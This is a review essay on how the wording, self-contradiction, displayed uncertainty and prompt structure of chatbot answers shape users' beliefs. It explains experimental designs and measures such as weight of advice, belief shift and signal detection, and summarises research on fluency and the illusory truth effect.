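# How fluency, contradiction, displayed uncertainty and prompt structure affect what users believe from AI chatbots: experiments and their design

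## The four features and what counts as belief

An AI chatbot's answer may be written smoothly or clumsily, may contradict itself, and may carry a warning or a confidence score. The user may have asked a neutral question or a leading one. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction vary these features in experiments while keeping the claim in the answer the same, and measure how far people move towards or away from that claim.

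Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports that 38% of respondents to a nine-country survey had used generative AI to get information in the previous week, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024. AI answers still contain errors. On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from which Artificial Analysis has dropped the questions that models had already mastered, the best model (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2) gets 79% right. Its net score (correct answers minus wrong ones) is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong, and the rest are partial answers or refusals. Chatbots do better on more ordinary questions, though unevenly. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but some presented outdated rules as current or applied one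 UK nation's rules to all four.

### One wrong answer in four versions

In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) used the question of whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The correct answer is no, as the share is a little under half. The wrong answer they showed to participants began with "yes" but then contradicted it by putting Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes the share about 50%.

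Suppose the chatbot's plain answer is "Yes, more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil." Each version below changes one feature of that answer. The versions are illustrations, and only the contradictory one is based on a real answer.

| Feature | What the user meets |
|---|---|
| Fluency | "Yes: of the people of South America, the part resident in Brazil is one exceeding two thirds." |
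| Contradiction | "Yes, more than two thirds. Brazil has about 213 million people and South America about 430 million." |
| Displayed uncertainty | The plain answer, with a label underneath: "Confidence: 55%" |
| Prompt structure | The plain answer, in reply to "Why do more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil?" |

All four are interface features, meaning aspects of how an answer is worded, delivered, marked or requested that can change while the claim stays the same.

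Fluency is how easily a reader can take in and understand an answer. It depends on both the wording and how the answer is displayed. Streaming an answer, or showing it piece by piece as the model produces it, gives a different reading experience from showing the finished paragraph at once. Length and detail are separate from fluency, since a twelve-word answer can be fluent and a long, detailed one can be hard to read. They are easy to confuse with fluency because chatbot answers tend to be both smooth and detailed. When Kim and colleagues added a supporting explanation to a bare answer, participants agreed with the answer more often. But the explanation added facts and length as well as well-written sentences, so the result is evidence about explanations rather than fluency.

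A contradiction is a pair of statements by the AI that cannot both be true. They can appear in one answer, as in the Brazil case, or across repeated answers to the same question or several turns of a conversation. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people work through questions with ChatGPT, and in one session the chatbot dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and later to 2006. A change like this is a contradiction if the chatbot simply supplies the new year, because both claims stand and the reader has to choose between them. If it withdraws the first date ("I gave the wrong year earlier"), it has made a correction. Answers that differ because the facts have changed are not contradictions either. A chatbot that gives one benefit rate in March and another in May may have been right both times.

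The reader also has to notice the contradiction. Kim and colleagues thought most people would notice those in their materials, because the answers were short and needed no special knowledge, but they warn that a contradiction in long technical prose may have little or no effect.

The Brazil case shows how hard it is to change only one thing. The contradictory version contains two population figures that the plain version lacks. A fairer comparison would be an equally detailed answer whose figures support the "yes", say 213 million out of 310 million. But that answer would contain a false number, while the numbers in the contradictory one are roughly true. A reader who rejects the contradictory answer may be reacting to the contradiction or using the populations to work out the truth. One of Kim and colleagues' participants seems to have done both, remarking that the answer contradicted itself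 and that the real percentage was "closer to 50%".

Displayed uncertainty is any sign to the user that the answer may be wrong, in words, numbers, labels or highlighting. A hedge ("I think", "probably") is part of the text that the model writes, so adding one also changes the sentence and perhaps its fluency. A confidence score, such as 55%, appears outside the text, and the interface designer decides how to calculate it and where to put it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), a study of recorded chatbot conversations, counts hedges, strong assertions of certainty, disclaimers and refusals as separate features. This separation makes sense because a refusal makes no claim to believe, and a standing notice that AI can make mistakes appears under right and wrong answers alike. Such a notice has no cue validity, which is how well a displayed sign tracks whether the answer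 is correct. A confidence score has some cue validity if answers with low scores are wrong more often than answers with high scores.

Prompt structure is the wording, direction and order of the request to the model, along with any instructions that the interface adds. Unlike the other three features, it can change the claim itself. Kim and colleagues used this to produce their materials. They asked ChatGPT why the incorrect option was the correct one, and it wrote an argument for the wrong answer. They also gave it a standing instruction to write one paragraph of at most 180 words, because its answers had otherwise ranged from 48 to 213 words. Participants saw neither the leading question nor the instruction, but an ordinary user who types a leading question may read the reply differently because of how they asked. An experiment on prompts therefore has to separate the prompt's effect on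 the reader from its effect on what the model writes.

### Belief, confidence, trust, reliance, verification

A person's belief in a claim is how probable they think it is, and belief revision is the change in that probability from before the AI's answer to after it. Someone who gave the Brazil claim a 30% chance before reading the answer and 60% after has revised by 30 points, though other scales are possible. A yes-or-no choice can miss even a large revision, because someone who moves from 55% to 95% would choose yes both times.

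Confidence is how sure people are of their own final answer, not the confidence score that a chatbot displays. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health questions, uses the term "decision confidence" for a related idea, which is how able people feel to tell when they should rely on a chatbot at all.

Trust is an attitude towards the system. Reliance is the behaviour of adopting a particular answer or acting on it, and overreliance is adopting an answer that is wrong. These terms come from older research on automation, and studies of chatbots mostly keep to them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), however, classifies a published trust questionnaire as "subjective reliance". The questionnaire includes an item on whether the AI system is honest, which is a different matter from whether a person will accept the next answer they read.

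Verification is checking a claim by opening a source, searching elsewhere or asking the chatbot to back it up. Biswas and Lin, who had only transcripts, sorted users' replies into three kinds: checking (asking for evidence or confirmation), challenging (disputing the answer or offering a correction) and accepting (carrying on without visibly doing either). They point out that these labels record visible acts. Someone who looked the matter up in another window and then carried on counts as accepting, and a transcript cannot show what anyone privately believed.

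Agreement with an answer and confidence can move in opposite directions. When Kim and colleagues showed people only a wrong answer, 78.2% agreed with it, and average confidence was 4.92 on a seven-point scale. When the same answers came with clickable sources, agreement fell to 68.2% and confidence rose to 5.43. People were rating their confidence in whatever answer they had chosen, so a researcher who had collected only those ratings might have wrongly concluded that sources made the wrong answers more convincing. Providing sources also did not ensure that people checked them, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

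Trust is also a poor guide to whether users check a chatbot's answers. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, of whom 67% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it and 37% that they generally trust the chatbot's answers. The correlation between the two was .01. Like Pyae, I would treat that figure with caution, because trust and checking were each measured with a single self-report item and most of the respondents were young students. When five people who had given the same response to every item were excluded, the correlation was −.12, which is compatible with either no link or a modest one in the expected direction, with more trust going with less checking.

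People can use AI heavily while trusting it little. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who were sceptical of AI's competence but used it anyway, because it was always available and nobody was there to judge them. One admitted to using it "way more than I probably should". Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is. In Simon's much larger survey, 75% of those who used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, but users were more likely to turn to AI for convenience than for reliability. When asked for their main reasons, 64% chose speed and ease and 21% chose reliability.

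Relying on an AI may also lead people to trust it. In an experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants who saw an AI-written explanation beside an answer accepted more answers and reported more trust in the AI that produced them. However, they did not trust the explanation any more than other supporting material. They may have accepted the answers first and then inferred that the AI must be accurate.

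### Why right and wrong answers need separate counts

Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its users accept 80% of its answers whether these are right or wrong. The users end up correct 68% of the time. If a warning cuts their acceptance of right and wrong answers alike to 70%, overreliance falls, but they are now correct only 62% of the time. The warning has made them more suspicious without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so most of the additional answers they reject are right.

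So the useful result is a pair of figures, one for right answers and one for wrong. Kim and colleagues provide both:

| Added to the bare answer | Agreement when the AI was right | Agreement when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as an aid to judgement should. Averaging over right and wrong answers would have hidden this effect almost completely, since overall agreement was 72.7% with a bare answer and 70.8% with sources.

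In the top row, people agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones. Kim and colleagues had deliberately picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so many participants probably leaned towards the wrong option before they saw the AI's answer. Agreement therefore reflects both the chatbot's influence and what people already thought, so these percentages should not be taken as estimates for everyday use.

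Reducing overreliance seems easier than improving appropriate reliance, which means relying on an answer when it is right and not when it is wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a test of three interventions. Each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance, and in some conditions people grew more confident after making a poor decision.

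### Terms for reading the experiments

Random assignment means chance decides who sees which version of an answer, or which version goes with which question. Without it, a difference in belief might come only from differences between the people or the questions. In a between-participants design each person sees one version, while in a within-participants design each person sees several and researchers compare that person's beliefs across them. Comparing people with themselves helps because some people agree with nearly everything.

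Kim and colleagues used a within-participants design. Each person answered eight questions and saw every combination of a right or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources. The drawback of this design is that people notice the contrast between versions. One participant called the absence of links "a red flag", and 29 reported going against the AI's answer when it had no sources. Someone who had never seen a source in the experiment might not have seen their absence as a problem.

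An interaction is present when the effect of one thing depends on another. In the table, for example, the effect of sources depends on whether the AI was right. A confound is something else that varies along with the feature under study and could explain the result. For example, Kim and colleagues found contradictions in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers afterwards, rather than inserting them. Participants agreed less with those three than with the consistent ones, but the three also concerned different questions, and their wrong answers may have looked less plausible to begin with.

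Preregistration means recording the design and planned analysis before collecting data, so that nobody can pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. Kim and colleagues preregistered their study, including the rules by which they excluded 12 of their 320 respondents. They also preregistered the comparison of contradictory and consistent answers, but that did not remove the confound.

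## How a change of belief is measured

To measure how far a chatbot changed someone's belief, researchers usually use the judge-advisor system, a procedure from the psychology of advice. A person (the judge) makes a first judgement, sees advice from another person, an algorithm or a chatbot, and then makes a final judgement. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that the first judgement shows who already agreed with the AI's advice before seeing it, which agreement rates cannot show.

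### Weight of advice

When the judgements are numbers, the usual measure is weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose someone guesses that 70% of South America's people live in Brazil, a chatbot says 50%, and the person settles on 64%. They have moved 6 of the 20 points towards the chatbot's answer, so the weight they gave its advice is 0.3. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully.

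A weight of 0.3 is fairly typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Researchers often take 50% as the rational amount because averaging two independent estimates tends to cancel some of the error in each, but that holds only if the two are about equally accurate. Someone who knows nothing about South America should move much further towards a chatbot that has looked up the figures.

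The average can also hide what individuals do. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from a person who ignores the advice 70% of the time and adopts it fully the other 30%. In their experiment, 89 people estimated the mix of blue and orange in a display before and after seeing a machine's estimate, and simple averaging best described most of them. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, but in some studies people rejected the advice outright more often than they compromised. So if a warning label lowers the mean weight, it may have made everyone slightly warier or made a few people dismiss the answer entirely.

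The formula divides by zero when the advice equals the first estimate. Dropping those trials loses the cases in which the AI may have made people surer of what they already thought. When the advice is close to the first estimate, the formula can give extreme values. For example, a person who guesses 51%, hears 50% and ends on 53% gets a weight of −2. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers often clip such values to 0 or 1, which can mask the true size of the effect. One alternative divides the distance moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still left to the advice. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't show whether the person moved toward the advice or away from it. With a first guess of 70% and advice of 50%, final answers of 65% and 80% both score 0.25.

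Regression avoids the division by treating the final judgement as a weighted sum of the first judgement and the advice, and estimating the weights from all the trials together. Rosbach and colleagues did this with 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and found that the AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that regression weights may not match the average of individual weights, because trials with a large gap between first estimate and advice influence them more. Regression weights are also hard to interpret when the person and the AI work from the same information, because their estimates then rise and fall together.

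A chatbot often gives a verdict without a number. A user might think a claim is 40% likely, read that it is true, and move to 60%. The weight of advice is then 0.33 if "true" means 100% and 0.5 if it means 80%, but the chatbot's answer doesn't show which is meant. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) therefore collected a yes-or-no prediction and a seven-point confidence rating, both before and after the AI's advice.

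### Belief switch and belief shift

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, need to know only which side the AI took. Their participants placed each belief on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not rest on 50, so everyone had to lean one way. A belief switch occurs when the final position is on the other side of 50 from the first. Belief shift is the number of points moved in the AI's direction:

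belief shift = a × (final − first)

Here, *a* is +1 if the AI supports the claim and −1 if it opposes it. The table applies both measures to five invented users after a chatbot tells them a claim is true. The last column uses Wu and colleagues' categories.

| First | Final | Agrees with the AI at the end | Switch | Shift | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | Yes | Yes | +20 | Flip |
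| 49% | 51% | Yes | Yes | +2 | Flip |
| 60% | 90% | Yes | No | +30 | Reinforcement |
| 10% | 45% | No | No | +35 | Weakening |
| 70% | 60% | Yes | No | −10 | Deviation |

The user who moved furthest towards the AI still disagrees with it, and one who moved away still agrees. A researcher who recorded only yes-or-no answers, even both before and after, would detect the two flips but miss the other changes. Such changes were common in Wu and colleagues' experiment, where 28.7% of responses were reinforcements and 9.0% were weakenings.

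Belief shift, as a measure, relies on readers knowing which side the AI took. A reader who mistakes the AI's "false" for "true" and moves toward "true" is counted as having moved against the AI. Wu and colleagues asked participants which side the AI was on, and about one answer in ten was wrong.

Equal shifts in percentage points do not always mean equal changes in belief, and odds capture the difference better. A move from 95% to 99% is only four points, but it cuts the person's estimated chance of being wrong from 1 in 20 to 1 in 100.

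### How far a reader should move

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A belief of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, or 0.67, and a belief of 60% is odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change them:

final odds = first odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The user who went from 40% to 60% raised their odds from 0.67 to 1.5, which multiplied them by 2.25. In effect, they treated the AI as 2.25 times as likely to say "true" of a true claim as of a false one.

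Suppose a user thinks a claim is 40% likely to be true, then moves to 60% after an AI says it is true. Whether they moved far enough depends on how accurate they think the AI is. If they believe it is right 80% of the time, for true and false claims alike, they should expect it to say "true" for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a ratio of 4. Their odds should therefore rise fourfold, from 0.67 to 2.67, which is a probability of about 73%. By their own estimate of the AI's accuracy, they should have moved about 33 points, not 20.

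The words "whichever way the truth lies" matter because a chatbot can be more accurate on true claims than on false ones. Suppose it calls 95% of true claims true, but also 35% of false ones. If half the claims it judges are true, it is still right 80% of the time. But its "true" answers have a likelihood ratio of only 2.7 (95/35), so the user's belief should rise only to about 64%. The calculation also assumes that the AI knows something the user does not. If both got their information from the same web page, the user's belief should change less.

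Weight of advice can also give a negative score to a user who updates sensibly, as a calculation with odds shows. A user who is 70% sure of a claim reads "True. Confidence: 60%". If the chatbot's answers with that score are right 60% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and its evidence is independent of the user's, the answer should multiply the user's odds by 1.5, raising their belief to about 78%. With 60% entered as the advice, weight of advice would be −0.8, as if the user had rejected the chatbot's answer.

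To compare users with this standard, a researcher has to ask them how accurate they think the AI is. Their answers also help to explain an experiment's results. For example, a confidence label might lower users' estimates of the AI's accuracy, or it might change how fully they act on those estimates without changing the estimates themselves.

### Telling caution from better judgement

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, agreement with right and wrong answers had to be counted separately. Signal detection theory turns such a pair of rates into two different quantities. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, treat following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, in which H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate:

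sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion measures how reluctant they are to accept an answer, whether right or wrong. It is negative when they accept readily and positive when they tend to refuse.

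Suppose a chatbot's makers add a warning, and agreement changes as follows.

| | Agreement with correct answers | Agreement with incorrect answers | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| With the warning | 80% | 35% | 1.23 | −0.23 |

The warning cut agreement with incorrect answers from 60% to 35%, mostly by making users more cautious about all answers. Users did get somewhat better at spotting wrong answers, since sensitivity rose by 0.20, but the criterion moved by 0.54. If the warning had changed only the criterion, users would have agreed with about 77% of correct answers and 39% of incorrect ones, close to what happened. If it had changed only sensitivity, the figures would have been about 92% and 56%.

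General caution may still be useful, depending on how accurate the chatbot is. On yes-or-no questions, the warning would raise users' own accuracy from 70% to 74% with a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, but lower it from 80% to 77% with one that is right 80% of the time. The warning would help only if the chatbot were right less than about 71% of the time. The harm from each kind of mistake also matters. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) defines over-reliance as a criterion "too lenient for the stakes", so a criterion that suits a pub quiz would be too lenient for a drug dose.

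In experiments, interventions can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity. Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a given theme was present. Those who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than those with no AI, but sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. The criterion here measures willingness to say yes to the puzzle, which is related to willingness to accept the AI but is not the same thing. *Re-examining the bad news game* re-analyses experiments on *Bad News*, a game meant to help people recognise misinformation, and reports that in all but two cases the game made players more sceptical of headlines in general without making them better at telling true from false.

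The result also depends on which answers the researcher counts. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, and counted only cases where people had first disagreed with the AI. On average, people then took the AI's advice 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about +0.63 under the formulas above, so people were not very good at knowing when to change their minds and were reluctant to do so.

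The z value is infinite for rates of 0% and 100%, which are common when each person sees only a few answers. The usual correction adds half an agreement to the count and one to the number of answers, so four agreements out of four become 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. This makes z finite but cannot make up for having so few answers. Kim and colleagues showed each person one answer of each kind, which is too few to give a useful sensitivity score for each person and version.

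### Calibration and discrimination

People's confidence in their final answers can have poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. About 80% of the answers that a well-calibrated person gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

Two hypothetical users, Ana and Ben, each get 70 of 100 questions right. Ana says she is 70% sure of every answer, so her calibration is perfect, but her confidence doesn't help identify the 30 mistakes. Ben says he is 95% sure of each right answer and 85% sure of each wrong one. His average confidence is 92%, which makes him badly overconfident, but his discrimination is perfect, and anyone who knew this pattern could pick out every error.

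The Brier score, a common summary measure, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower scores are better. Ana scores 0.21 and Ben 0.22. A study that reported only Brier scores would make them look almost identical, even though Ana needs to learn which answers to doubt and Ben needs to lower his confidence.

A rating of 5 out of 7 is not a probability, so rating scales can measure discrimination but not calibration. Kaliuzhna, Chambon and colleagues (2012), in *Belief Revision and Delusions*, asked people with schizophrenia and a comparison group to date historical events before and after seeing another person's answer. In the comparison group, the average error fell from 28.2 years to 15.8, and confidence rose from 2.20 to 2.60 on a five-point scale. Both changes were in the right direction, but the scale cannot show whether people's final confidence was justified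 or too high.

### PaperTrail: less trust, the same reliance

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tests an interface for asking an AI about scientific papers. The interface breaks the AI's answers and the papers into separate claims, and shows which of the AI's claims the papers support and what the answers leave out. 26 researchers edited AI-written drafts, once with this interface and once with ordinary links to source passages. The study measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by how much of the draft remained after editing, with 1 meaning no changes.

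| Measure | Source links | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | .525 |

Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with source links, but kept just as much of its text. Researchers might have concluded that PaperTrail made people more careful if they had used only a questionnaire, or that it had no effect if they had measured only edits. With source links, people who trusted the AI more also edited less (a correlation of .57). With PaperTrail the correlation was .06, so trust scores could not have served as even a rough measure of reliance. Both correlations are imprecise because there were so few participants.

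Time pressure is a likely reason why participants could doubt a text and still not fix it. They were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each task, the system was slow, and they found PaperTrail harder to use than the plain version. One participant reported depending on the AI more because time was short.

Also, the trust questions were about the chatbot that answered participants' queries, while the reliance score was based on edits to a draft that the same model had written beforehand. The score counts words changed for whatever reason. Someone who checked every claim and found the draft sound would get the same score as someone who accepted it unchecked, and someone who rewrote it for style would seem sceptical. With 26 participants, the study cannot rule out a modest change in reliance, but it does show that a fall in trust is not evidence of a fall in reliance.

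### What before-and-after designs miss

Asking for a first judgement can change the second, because people who have committed themselves to an answer may stay close to it. This effect is known as anchoring, and some designs encourage it. Wu and colleagues left the first answer marked on the slider, and Kaliuzhna and colleagues had participants copy their first answer into a new booklet before reading the advice. Ordinary chatbot users often have no first answer to stay close to.

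In Berger and colleagues' data, people who had already given a wrong answer adopted the AI's correct one in 34% of cases. When a second person judged the same kind of disputed case without seeing the AI's advice, they agreed with the AI's correct answer 71% of the time. The gap suggests how large the effect of anchoring could be, but anchoring probably explains only part of it, because people who got a case wrong may have been worse at the task or have had reasons for their answer that the second person did not share.

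Rosbach and colleagues left two weeks between the unaided and the AI-aided estimates, which gives people time to forget their first answers. But a pathologist who looks at the same image twice may give different estimates even without AI, and some of that change will happen to be in the AI's direction. Researchers could measure how much by having another group judge the images twice without advice.

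Demand effects push in the opposite direction from the pull of the first answer. Participants can often guess what an experiment is about and may change their answers to fit. Wu and colleagues asked people to re-evaluate their beliefs in light of the AI's output, and then to rate how much it had influenced them. Someone who has read that instruction 20 times may move the slider out of politeness. These two biases may not cancel out, so the absolute size of a shift deserves less weight than the difference between the shifts produced by two versions of an answer under the same instructions. Even that difference can be biased if participants notice which feature is changing and guess its expected effect.

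The procedure also assumes that the user receives advice only once. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this assumption fits chatbots poorly, because people rephrase their questions, ask follow-up questions, and accept one part of an answer while rejecting another. If a user accepts a chatbot's argument but rejects its recommendation, a before-and-after score on the recommendation would show no influence.

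Most of these studies take their final measure of belief within minutes of the advice, and Wu and colleagues did not test whether the shifts they found lasted. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend waiting days or weeks when people use a chatbot for advice or planning, since the consequences take time to appear, but think immediate measurement is enough for factual tasks. A delay would be useful even for factual tasks when a study tests warnings or confidence scores, because readers may remember a claim for longer than the label shown with it, and the label's effect could fade within a week.

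## What psychology predicts for each feature

Psychologists had theories about ease, speed, consistency, confidence and questioning long before chatbots existed. Most of the evidence comes from studies of trivia statements, human advisers and service websites, so the theories' predictions about AI answers still need testing.

### Fluency: ease as a sign of truth

Smooth prose is thought to persuade because people treat the ease of reading a claim as a sign that it is true. They notice the ease but not its source. Good wording makes false claims easier to read as well as true ones, so it should increase belief in an answer about as much when the answer is wrong as when it is right. In signal detection terms, fluency should shift the criterion without changing sensitivity.

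*Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) explains why people might treat ease of processing as a sign that a claim is true. To judge a claim, people consider whether others believe it, whether it fits what they know, whether it is coherent, how much evidence supports it and whether the source is credible. They can assess each point slowly, by looking for facts, or quickly, by noticing how easy the claim is to process. The quick method has some basis, because familiar and coherent material is easier to process, but dark print also makes a claim easier to process. People were more likely to accept "Orsono is a city in Chile" when it was printed on white in dark blue than in light blue. Seeing a photograph of the singer Nick Cave made one group more likely to accept that he was alive and another group more likely to accept that he was dead.

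Most of the evidence concerns repetition, which makes a claim easier to process the next time. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had people rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for repeated statements, whether true or false, a result known as the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the larger effects that small studies tend to report. At that size, the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

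Chatbots often give their conclusion at the start of an answer and again at the end, and users may ask the same question again to be sure. In an experiment that Schwarz describes, people who heard one speaker give an opinion a single time guessed that 57% of others shared it. The guess was 72% when three speakers gave the opinion, and 67% when one speaker gave it three times. Someone who gets the same answer three times from one chatbot could likewise count one source as several.

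Repetition may work by some route other than ease, though. *Illusory implications*, a paper on how passing exposure to ideas creates beliefs, describes one proposal, that people believe any idea when they first meet it and need a further step to doubt it. Ye and colleagues discuss another, that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. Neither account explains why the colour of the print should matter on a first reading, so the colour experiments are better evidence for ease than the repetition experiments are. *Processing of veracity cues*, a study of true and false labels, notes that there are few colour experiments.

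Evidence about wording is more mixed. In *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (2025), ease of processing partly explained how credible readers found a text, but jargon did not lower credibility. Perhaps jargon makes a text harder to read but also makes its author seem more expert, and the two effects cancel out.

People may have learned from experience to link ease with truth. If so, they should be able to unlearn it. When experimenters trained people in settings where the easy-to-read statements were false, people began to treat ease as a sign of falsehood. *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* tests this account with colour contrast and with rotated images. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found the link harder to reverse when the ease came from repetition than when it came from colour. *When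 Fluency Signals Truth* reports that how much people rely on ease also depends on feedback about whether doing so has served them well before.

So users who have noticed several well-written errors from a chatbot should be less persuaded by its smooth prose. But they have to notice the errors first, and ease of reading won't help them do that. In the five experiments of *Truth feels easy* (712 participants), people found statements they knew to be true easier to read than statements they knew to be false. When they didn't know whether a statement was true, true statements were no easier to read than false ones.

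### When ease should matter less

Judging a claim for accuracy on first reading seems to protect people from the effect of repetition. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025), 527 people read product claims and later rated the repeated claims as truer than new ones. Another 519 people rated the truth of each claim when they first saw it, and repetition made no significant difference to their later ratings. Ye and colleagues find the same pattern across studies, with a repetition effect of 0.47 after passive reading and 0.10 after a truth judgement.

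This could be a problem for before-and-after experiments on chatbots, since the first judgement may suppress the fluency effect they are meant to detect. The protection may also be temporary, because people might just be remembering their first judgement. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which the illusory truth effect returned after a week.

Phrasing a claim as a question also weakens the effect of repetition. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025), in *"Questioning" the truth effect*, showed people sentences such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia", either as statements or as questions. Among 325 participants, repetition raised truth ratings by 1.04 standard deviations for statements and 0.31 for questions. The reduction was similar when people saw the question first and later judged the plain statement. When another 235 people saw a mixture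 of both forms, the effects were 0.31 for statements and 0.16 for questions, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on the design.

Wänke and Hansen (2015), in *Relative Processing Fluency*, argue that people respond less to how easy something is to process than to how far that ease departs from what they expected. Chatbot prose is uniformly smooth, so users may hardly notice the smoothness. One clumsy answer among nine smooth ones should be believed less than the same answer shown on its own.

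Finally, a change in how easy thinking feels may not change what people believe. Tamayo, Ayala and Olivera-La Rosa (2026), in *Limits of the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect in Real and Fake News Credibility Judgments*, asked 128 people to write either two or six reasons why a news headline was true, or why it was false. Six reasons felt harder to produce, with a median difficulty of 8.00 on a nine-point scale against 6.83 for two. The number of reasons had no reliable effect on credibility, either in this experiment or in a second one with 135 people, some of whom had only 20 seconds per reason. If people took ease as a sign of truth, those who struggled to find six reasons for believing a headline should have doubted it more.

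This is a failure for the theory, but not a decisive one, because even two reasons felt hard and so the difference in ease was small. Content should also have the opposite effect to ease, because six reasons give more support than two. Schwarz reports that people who only read arguments are more convinced the more they read, while people who have to think of the arguments themselves become less confident as the number grows. A chatbot that lists six reasons should therefore persuade more than one that lists two, but a chatbot that asks its user to come up with six might persuade less than one that asks for two.

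### Pace: quick, thoughtful or hard-working

A quick reply may suggest that the speaker knows the subject, but a slow one may suggest that the speaker has thought about it. On Schwarz's account, what people conclude from a feeling depends on which everyday theory the task brings to mind, so both effects could occur in different settings. A five-second pause may look like trouble before "7 × 8 = 56" but like care before advice on a tenancy dispute. If so, an experiment that uses only one kind of question could find that slower replies raise belief or lower it, depending on the question.

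The effort heuristic is the habit of judging something's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) applied a similar idea to waiting, in five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites. People sometimes preferred a site that showed signs of working on their request to one that returned the same results instantly. *Creating Reciprocal Value Through Operational Transparency* (Buell, Kim and Tsay, 2015) found that customers who could watch employees at work perceived more effort and valued the service more.

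For a chatbot, the equivalent is a running list of searches or a summary of its reasoning. The labour illusion requires visible work, so it gives no reason to expect a benefit from a blank delay. A blank delay should raise belief if people read it as deliberation and lower it if they take speed as a sign of competence. The labour illusion is about how much people value a service, and they may value a thorough search without believing its results. Visible work can also contain evidence about the answer. Users can learn something from a list of the sources a chatbot opened, but almost nothing from a moving progress bar.

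None of these theories gives a clear prediction for streaming, because streaming has several effects at once. It shows the first words sooner, may delay the last ones, can look like work in progress, and limits how fast people can read.

### Contradiction: a cheap test that people can miss

Epistemic vigilance refers to the checks people use to avoid accepting false information from others. Some checks concern the speaker's competence and honesty, and others concern the message. Checking whether a message is coherent takes little effort because it requires only the speaker's own words.

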